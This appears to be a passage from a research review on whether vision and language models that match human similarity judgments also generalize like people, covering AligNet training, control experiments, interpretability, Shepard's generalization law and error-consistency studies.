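
The students minimize

(1/B) Σ p log(p / q) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

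The first term measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p, averaged over the B triplets in a batch, and is zero when they match. The second term penalizes changes from the student's original weights θ₀, which helps preserve what the model learned in earlier training.

After training, seven student models, including classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models, scored nearly the same on Levels. They agreed with the majority of people on 65.7% to 68.6% of coarse triplets, compared with 35% to 57% before training. They also agreed on 58.9% to 62.9% of fine triplets and 93.1% to 94.2% of class-boundary triplets. In ViT-B, the representations of lizards moved away from those of plants and fruits and closer to those of other animals.

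The gain on fine triplets is surprising because the THINGS judgments contain few fine comparisons. But DINOv1, which already had the best score on fine triplets, didn't improve, and training made little difference to how well models matched people's ratings of fruits, vegetables and furniture.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before training, it was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer coarse triplets. In the main text, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues report correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 after training, but in the supplement they describe them as close to 0.4. Both figures are higher than the 0.33 correlation between response times and disagreement among the five people who judged each coarse triplet.

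### Better results on other tasks

The students also improved on tasks that don't involve similarity judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings:

- **One example per category:** accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On breeds of pets, DINOv2's accuracy was 2.7 times as high as before.
- **Distribution shift:** the classifier learned a category such as "dog" from some breeds and had to recognize others. All the models improved on all four benchmarks.
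- **ImageNet-A:** this dataset consists of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. Every model in the main comparison improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Other results were mixed. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on blurred or noisy pictures and by 1.4 points on drawings and sculptures, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, usually improved on the first two kinds of task, but it improved negligibly or got worse on unusual versions of ImageNet. The benefits may therefore be smaller for today's best vision models than for those in the main study.

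The effect of training also depends on the kind of judgment. DreamSim (Fu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes vision models on similarity judgments about computer-generated pictures. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) classes these judgments as mid-level, whereas the THINGS judgments mostly concern broad categories. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on DreamSim's kind of judgment got better at counting objects, retrieving pictures of a particular item and dividing a picture into its parts.

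DreamSim-style training can also make a model less accurate at its original task. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) applied it to models that predict a person's brain activity from pictures. When the judgments came from the same person, the models' agreement with them nearly tripled on average, but the accuracy of the brain predictions fell by 9.2%. This drop varied a lot between people.

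### Teaching a multimodal model the reasons

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* trains a model to explain its choices as well as make them. For each THINGS triplet, the researchers found the SPoSE dimension that most affected the predicted choice, and a language model wrote an explanation based on that dimension. They trained Qwen3-VL to produce the explanation and then the answer, and mixed in general tasks to limit forgetting.

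| Qwen3-VL | Odd-one-out accuracy before | After | Change on MMMU | Change on MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 53.4% | 56.8% | +3.12 | −1.57 |
| 8B | 52.3% | 57.0% | +3.55 | −0.05 |
| 30B | 55.4% | 56.2% | +4.34 | −3.58 |

The "before" scores come from models that reason step by step. MMMU and MMBench test how well models answer general questions about images. The changes are in percentage points. Training worked better than naming the dimension in the prompt, but the largest model gained less than one point over its "before" score, and its MMBench score fell the most.

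The changes on the general tests are hard to attribute to the human judgments, because the training data contained 228,000 general examples as well as 80,000 odd-one-out examples, and either part could have helped or hurt. The dimension used in the explanations comes from a model of many people's pooled choices rather than from people's own reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model sometimes added factual errors.

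### Human structure or a useful hierarchy?

AligNet's student models may have improved because they learned how people organize concepts, or just because they learned a sensible hierarchy, with dogs under animals and canoes under vehicles, that other labels could also have taught them.

To separate the two, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues repeated the procedure with a SigLIP teacher that they had not fitted to human judgments. Averaging the accuracies of the seven students gives:

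| | Original | Unfitted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| Levels, coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Levels, fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Levels, class-boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

The unfitted teacher produced about a third of the gain on THINGS, a little under half on coarse triplets, and about two thirds on fine and class-boundary triplets. The human judgments therefore account for much of the improvement in broad comparisons, but less of it on fine and class-boundary triplets.

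They account for even less of the improvement in classification from one example. The fitted teacher did better than the unfitted one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the differences were small compared with the gain over the original models. The choice of triplets mattered more. Triplets from the teacher's groups gave much better results than random triplets, and triplets based on ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those from the teacher's groups.

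The researchers also trained a network on AligNet's labels from random starting weights. It did almost as well as the other students on THINGS and on two of the four distribution-shift benchmarks. On ImageNet with one example per category, however, it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. A model can learn the broad layout of concepts from the simulated judgments, but it still needs other training to learn the details.

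In a separate experiment, 49 people rated the similarity of pairs of pictures on which the fitted and unfitted versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Both pictures in a pair came from the same ImageNet category. Every participant gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that the fitted version treated as more alike. This is good evidence that human judgments made the students more humanlike, although telling participants to ignore superficial visual features probably favoured the fitted version.

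Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, provide the strongest evidence that training on other labels can align a model's representations with people's. They took an existing model's embeddings of ImageNet pictures, found the three directions in which the pictures varied most, and split the pictures at the median of each direction, which gave eight broad classes. They then trained networks from scratch to predict only a picture's class.

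Mehta and Bonner trained a simple network on eight classes derived from CLIP, and it had a higher RSA score on THINGS than every existing model they compared it with, including versions of CLIP and DINO. They also made classes by hand, sorting ImageNet's categories by whether things are natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. A network trained on these classes agreed with people better than one trained on all 1,000 categories, though not as well as the one trained on the classes from CLIP. Eight classes based on raw pixels didn't have the same benefit, so a coarse grouping isn't enough by itself.

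RSA favours this kind of network because pairs from different broad categories dominate the score. Mehta and Bonner found an advantage within all ten categories they examined, but this doesn't rule out the category confound, because they compared each object with all 1,853 others. A gorilla's score still depended largely on how far the network placed it from engines and food. They also didn't include AligNet's students in the comparison, so the results don't show that training on eight classes works better than training on human judgments.

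The eight classes also draw on human knowledge. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and researchers chose handmade distinctions that are known to matter in human vision. But the study does show that a network can acquire much of the broad human layout without any similarity judgments.

Another control suggests that the content of the human judgments matters. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues fitted gLocal to false judgments, in which the odd one out was always an object that the person had not chosen. This either left the model unchanged or made it much worse at other tasks. The result rules out the idea that any set of labels would help, though another sensible hierarchy still might.

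*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) provides the other control. It trained video models on people's judgments of which social scenes are alike. The best model explained 17.2% of the variance in new judgments, compared with 12.3% for a control trained to imitate a language model. The estimated ceiling was 21.3%. The human judgments seem to have added something that the language model didn't supply, but the estimates are uncertain. A slightly weaker model explained 16.0%, with a 95% range of 10.9% to 21.6%, which includes the control's score.

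Training on human similarity judgments seems to help classification mostly by giving models a category hierarchy, which other sources could also provide. Human judgments make a clearer difference when the goal is to predict human judgments. A direct test would be to fit AligNet's teacher to broad category labels instead of the THINGS choices and leave every other step unchanged.

### Are humanlike models easier to interpret?

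Training on human judgments might also make a model's internal features easier for people to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could understand the features of six vision transformers. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders and showed people examples of where each one was active. People then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to appear, or described what it represented. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

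Models that agreed better with people on THINGS had features that were easier to locate (ρ = 0.84) and to describe (ρ = 0.85). Agreement on finer similarities, such as those in the DreamSim judgments, did not predict either result, and neither did how well a model classified or segmented pictures. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the picture, which had a correlation of 0.91 with how easy features were to locate.

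These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six models. The correlation with coarse agreement was weaker on Levels (0.71 for locating features) and not statistically significant. The ranking of models also conflicts with earlier results. The features of the supervised ViT-B were the easiest to locate and those of DINOv2 the hardest, so a correlation of 0.84 is possible only if ViT-B agreed with people more than DINOv2 did. But in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues' tests on THINGS, DINOv2 scored higher (51.2%) than ViT-B (34.9%). The two studies may have used differently trained ViT-Bs.

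Colin and colleagues suggest training models on odd-one-out judgments to make their features more interpretable. The idea is reasonable, but none of their six models had been trained this way. Running the same test on AligNet's students before and after training would show whether it works.

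## Whether agreement on similarity predicts humanlike generalization

A model that judges similarity as people do might also extend what it learns to new cases as people do. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but a similarity score may leave out too much information to predict how a model generalizes.

### Why similarity should matter

In 1987, Shepard proposed a law of generalization. The further apart two things are in a person's concept space, the less likely the person is to extend what they learned about one to the other, and the decline is exponential:

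g(d) = e^(−d)

At a distance of 0.5 this gives 0.61, and at a distance of 2 it gives 0.14.

Shepard derived the law from a simple problem, which *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) describes as a "consequential region" of unknown size. Suppose someone learns that one berry is edible. Edible berries fill some region of the map, but the person doesn't know how large it is. If the map is a line and the region has length s, a second berry at distance d is also inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is larger than s. For a berry at distance 1, that is 50% if the region has length 2 and 75% if it has length 4. The person has to average over all possible lengths. If a length of s has probability density s · e^(−s), the average is exactly exponential:

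∫ s e^(−s) (1 − d/s) ds = e^(−d), with s running from d to infinity

Other plausible assumptions about the sizes give similar curves.

Shepard's own evidence was less direct. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, point out that it concerned how often people confuse two items, which isn't the same as generalizing from one to the other. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested generalization itself. They showed people two photographs of animals, fruits or vegetables and asked how likely the second was to have a made-up enzyme if the first had it. They then compared 390,819 of these answers with other people's similarity ratings of the same pairs:

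| | Animals | Fruits | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between similarity and generalization | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Highest correlation that the noise allows | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The second row gives a limit for each correlation, based on how well two halves of each dataset agreed. Relative to that limit, the correlations are 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72. Much of the apparent weakness for vegetables is therefore due to noise. Similarity and generalization are closely related in people, but not identical.

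The evidence for the exponential shape is weaker. An exponential curve explained 52% of the variance in generalization between animals, and a straight line explained 50%. Marjieh and colleagues also fitted the curve to the same judgments they had used to build each map.

For models, there is a further reason to expect a link. Many simple learning methods use an embedding only through its dot products. Ridge regression, for example, which fits a linear rule with a penalty on large weights, predicts the outcome for a new item x as

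f(x) = Σ aᵢ (x · xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the items it has already seen, and the numbers aᵢ depend only on their outcomes and on their dot products with one another. If two systems have the same dot products and learn in this way, they will generalize identically.

### Why a similarity score may not be enough

Real models match people only partly, and they may differ from people on the very distinction a new task requires. In the earlier example with a mouse, an elephant, a scooter and a bus, one model left out size altogether but still had a CKA of 0.71 with people's map. That model could quickly learn to separate animals from vehicles, but it could never learn to separate small things from large ones because it puts the mouse and the elephant in the same place.

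Generalization also depends on the learning rule, so two learners with the same map can generalize differently. Suppose an object of size 1 earns one point and an object of size 2 earns two. A learner that copies the nearest known case will expect an object of size 4 to earn two points, while a learner that fits a straight line will expect it to earn four.

Braun, Grant and Saxe show that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its similarities either. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute

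y = W₂ W₁ x

If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but changes the hidden representations, and usually the similarities between them. For example, multiplying the activity of a hidden unit for size by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten would make size dominate the similarities without changing the network's answers. Two networks with identical hidden layers can also give different answers if their outgoing weights differ.

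Braun, Grant and Saxe proved that linear networks with the lowest error on a second, unseen dataset can still have almost arbitrary hidden representations. The same is true of networks that are most robust to noise in their inputs. But the networks least affected by random changes to their weights all have the same similarity matrix, which reflects the structure of the task.

They also rearranged a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 pictures formed an image of two elephants. The network still assigned every training picture to the same class as before. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

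The result also applies best to a finished network, whose outgoing weights can compensate for a strange hidden layer. A new learner that has to work from the hidden layer with only a few examples starts without such weights, so the similarities matter again. Most of the experiments on generalization train a new learner this way.

### Generalizing well and generalizing as people do

Two systems can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Error consistency measures how far their right and wrong answers coincide beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

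κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures, and κ will be 0. If they agree on 84%, κ will be 0.5.

A model can also differ from people by doing better than they do. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 846 word analogies that people had already completed. Raters preferred the answers of five of the models to the human ones. For "diary is to person as crown is to", models wrote "monarch", which scored higher than the best human answer, "king". Answers from two groups of people had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.78 to 0.83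 between people and models. The models' advantage came mainly from a tail of weak human answers, which a model would also have to produce to imitate people. The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

### Alignment and accuracy

Sucholutsky and Griffiths offer both a theory and a large test of how alignment affects accuracy. In the theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog or to the canoe?" If the student's map disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of such comparisons, the answers are like messages over a noisy line that flips some of the bits. Each answer then carries only

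C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers that the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C:

| Comparisons on which student and teacher disagree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 75% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees 90% of the time can reverse every answer and learn as fast as one who disagrees 10% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or low alignment learn well from a few examples and models in between learn badly.

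Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this with 491 vision models and more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They measured how well a simple classifier learned 100 categories from 1 to 80 examples each, and found the U. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in accuracy after one example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures in the similarity judgments. The same shape appeared on unusual versions of ImageNet:

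| Five models with | Misleading photographs | Paintings, toys and statues | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest alignment | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Average alignment | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| The lowest alignment | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

These gaps partly reflect how good the models are in general. After Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, a U-shaped measure of alignment correlated with these three scores at only 0.17 to 0.24.

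The low end of the U is harder to attribute to the theory. The theory puts the worst point at 50% agreement, but the test put it at the average alignment of the 491 models. To reverse its answers, a student also needs information that its map is backwards, which a standard classifier lacks. Differences between model families offer a simpler explanation. All the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so they could raise the low end for reasons unrelated to the theory.

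Later studies also link high alignment to better generalization. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that models that better match human brain activity also generalize better and are more similar to one another. AligNet's training on simulated human judgments made vision models more accurate and more robust. But all of these studies measure generalization by correct answers, so none shows that aligned models make the same mistakes as people.

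### Learning hidden rules from photographs

Demircan and colleagues directly compared models' generalization with people's. Their participants learned hidden rules about photographs from THINGS and never saw the same photograph twice, so they had to generalize on every trial.

In the first task, 91 people delivered 120 gifts to one of two dinosaurs with opposite tastes and found out after each delivery whether it was right. The correct dinosaur depended on whether the object scored above or below the median on one of three dimensions: how metallic, food-related or animal-related it was. In the second task, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and then saw how many points each was worth. The points rose with one of the same three dimensions. People learned the rules within a few trials.

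Demircan and colleagues then tested 86 models on the same sequences. For each trial, they fitted a simple linear learner to the model's embeddings of the photographs the person had already seen, and used it to predict the person's next choice. They scored the predictions with McFadden's R². All but one model predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places for categories and the top six for rewards.

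Sixteen models, 14 of them versions of CLIP, predicted people's responses on the category task better than the human-derived dimensions that defined the tasks. Seven models did so on the reward task, including six versions of CLIP. People may therefore use information about the objects that the dimensions leave out.

Several measures of a model went along with how well it predicted people's choices:

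| Measure | Rank correlation with the fit to people's choices |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the tasks' human-derived dimensions (CKA) | 0.67 |
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy after linear probing | 0.61 |
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy, zero-shot | 0.54 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Agreement with a separate set of similarity ratings | 0.35 |
| Agreement on the fine-grained DreamSim judgments | None found |
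| Agreement on which parts of a picture matter | −0.48 |

This is the most direct evidence that agreement on similarity goes with humanlike generalization, but the study's design made a link more likely. The rules came from dimensions that researchers had extracted from the THINGS odd-one-out judgments, so a model that captured those judgments already had the dimensions it needed for the tasks. The correlation of 0.35 with separate ratings is probably a better guide to how strong the link would be with other rules.

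Accuracy could also produce part of the correlation. People chose correctly on most trials, so a model that learns the rule quickly will predict most of their choices even if it shares none of their errors. Demircan and colleagues show examples of CLIP and people making the same mistake, but they don't report how often this happened beyond chance.

If closer agreement on similarity caused more humanlike generalization, training a model on human judgments should make it generalize more like people do. Demircan and colleagues compared three sets of human-aligned models with their original versions. Two sets came from DreamSim and gLocal, and the third came from Harmonization, which trains classifiers to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important.

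None of the three methods consistently improved the prediction of people's choices. DreamSim made it worse, while gLocal and Harmonization helped some models but not others. The gLocal result is the most informative because that method had the best chance of success. It used the same kind of judgments that had produced the tasks, and it brought most of the models closer to the tasks' dimensions. Both gLocal and Harmonization also made the models more accurate on the tasks on average, so the models got better at learning the rules without reliably becoming more like people.

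The earlier comparison of image-only and image-text models also shows that a model closer to the tasks' dimensions doesn't necessarily match people's choices better. Models trained with both objectives predicted the choices best.

### Learning to learn

People need representations that will serve for tasks they haven't met yet. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, asked whether this demand alone makes a model more humanlike. They used no human judgments in training:

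1. A sparse autoencoder broke down CLIP's activations into thousands of features, such as one for fabric items and one for small animals.
2. Each feature became a task, in which a network had to work out from a short sequence of pictures and outcomes which pictures had the feature.
3. The network received its pictures from one of four existing vision models through a linear transformation, which it could adjust during training.
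4. After training, the researchers kept only this transformation and compared the transformed embeddings with the original ones.

The transformed embeddings predicted people's odd-one-out choices better for all four vision models on THINGS and in 11 of 12 comparisons on Levels. They also predicted people's choices in category learning better for all four models. In reward learning, they predicted choices better only for MAE and DINOv3, and the researchers found no meaningful difference for SigLIP2 and CLIP.

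A control network trained on the same tasks, but it had a separate output for each task and saw each picture on its own, so it didn't have to work out which task it faced. Its embeddings usually predicted people's behavior less well, which suggests that the pressure to learn new tasks quickly helped beyond the content of the tasks. The content also mattered, since tasks built from textures and object parts usually worked less well than tasks built from more abstract features.

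In this study, one change to a model improved both its agreement with people on similarity and its learning in most cases, as expected if both depend on the same structure. But the change didn't affect similarity alone, so a flexible representation could have caused the two improvements separately. SigLIP2 and CLIP also moved closer to people on similarity without clearly improving at reward learning. The training used no human judgments, but its tasks came from CLIP, which had learned from captions written by people.

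### Patterns of errors

Mistakes offer a stricter test than overall choices. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks with the same architecture on different mixtures of two goals, labelling pictures and modelling what pictures look like:

objective = (1 − α) · log P(label | picture) + α · log P(picture)

At α = 0, a network learns only to label, and at α = 1, it learns only the distribution of pictures. (The researchers also rescaled the second term so that neither goal swamped the other.) They then compared the networks with people on six benchmarks. The best match was always a mixture, though not always the same one:

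| Measure of agreement with people | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture matter | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Similarity of distorted picture patches | 0.6 |
| Error consistency on distorted photographs | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Reliance on shape instead of texture | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How people's labels for a picture are divided | 0.8 |

Similarity and error consistency peaked at about the same mixture, which supports a link between them. But people judged the similarity of small distorted patches rather than concepts, and the network that best matched their judgments wasn't the one that best matched their uncertainty.

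Chang Ortega and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's errors matched people's errors better than any of their own networks' errors did. Yet in the tests by Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's odd-one-out choices on THINGS were only about as humanlike as those of self-supervised models trained on ImageNet. A high rank on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank on the other, but the two tests obtained answers from the model in different ways, so the results don't prove that the measures themselves diverge.

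*Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors people and models made in memory tasks. Both saw a sequence of pictures and judged whether two of them matched in category, identity or position. The researchers correlated how often people and models got each trial right. The best model reached 64% of the consistency that people showed with one another.

Vision-language models matched this pattern less well than most of the smaller networks trained on the tasks, even though some came close to human accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded it. Enlarging one of the small networks made it more accurate but did not make its errors more humanlike.

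Similarity may explain another of their results. Networks given pictures matched people's errors much better than networks given symbols for the same objects, with correlations about 0.20 higher. The symbols for identity make any two cars equally different, so they don't make any pair easier to confuse than another. Embeddings of pictures place some cars closer together than others, and people also confuse some cars more easily than others.

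Bai and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had learned from symbols, freezing its memory component, and retraining only its input and output connections on pictures. After retraining, its correlation with people was 0.45, the same as for a network that had learned from pictures throughout. The arrangement of the inputs therefore seems to matter more than what the memory component originally learned from. However, the pictures passed through a vision model already trained on a large collection of images, and that training could explain the benefit for reasons that have little to do with similarity.

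### Extending properties from one category to another

Language models can be tested without pictures, using property induction, in which a person learns that one category has an unfamiliar property and judges whether another has it too. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones are more likely to think that sparrows have them than that whales do. People also draw stronger conclusions from typical members of a category. As *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) explains, they extend a property to all birds more readily from robins than from penguins.

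Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave such problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as broadly humanlike. But both models were trained on text about robins and sparrows, so they may have relied on memorized links between animals and their properties.

Sobotka and colleagues ruled this out by inventing everything. They arranged eight nonsense creatures in a tree, so that creatures on nearby branches shared more properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of existing language models. One sentence might say that a bisder chubbles bragely. The researchers never told the models whether a ruper, the bisder's closest relative, does so too, and measured

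advantage = log P(the bisder's property | ruper) − average log P(a distant creature's property | ruper)

The models extended the property to the closer relative more readily than to distant ones. This advantage disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties that defined the tree. The models' activations also became more similar for creatures that shared a deeper category, and in one model, clustering the activations recovered the whole tree.

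Larger models showed a smaller advantage after the same amount of training. They memorized the individual facts faster, which may have made the categories less useful. This fits the earlier results in which greater capability did not come with more humanlike behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that similarity and generalization develop together inside a language model. It doesn't show that a model that agrees more with people about similarity will also generalize more like them, because it compared the model with the invented tree and included no people. The effects might also be weaker with a larger, messier set of categories.

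The prompt can also change how a model generalizes. When Sobotka and colleagues added sentences to the prompt whose grouping conflicted with the categories from training, the models soon followed the prompt's grouping. Measuring similarity without such a prompt would lead researchers to predict the wrong generalization here.

### An experiment that would decide it

Vision models that agree most with people on similarity learn new categories more accurately from a few examples when the photographs resemble those in the similarity judgments. Models that agree more with people also tend to predict people's choices better in tasks with hidden rules about metal, food and animals. Both results are correlations across models that differ in many other ways. When researchers increased models' agreement with people, the models didn't reliably predict people's choices better, so agreement on similarity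 hasn't been shown to cause humanlike generalization in any of these tasks.

A decisive experiment would change only a model's agreement with people on similarity, and then look at its mistakes:

1. Make two versions of the same vision model. Fit one to human similarity judgments and the other to an equally orderly set of similarities that people don't share, and check that both learn new categories equally accurately.
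2. Choose rules that don't come from similarity judgments, such as where an animal lives or whether an object needs electricity.
3. Use each version, with the same learning method, to predict which new items people will get wrong, and select items on which the predictions differ.
4. Have people learn the rules, and compare their mistakes with both sets of predictions, using the agreement between two groups of people as the ceiling.

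If the version whose similarity judgments were closer to people's also shared more of their mistakes, neither accuracy nor rules taken from the similarity data could explain the difference. If the two versions matched people's mistakes equally well, the correlations found so far would more likely reflect what good models have in common. Repeating the test with other learning methods would show whether the answer depends on how the model learns as well as on its map.
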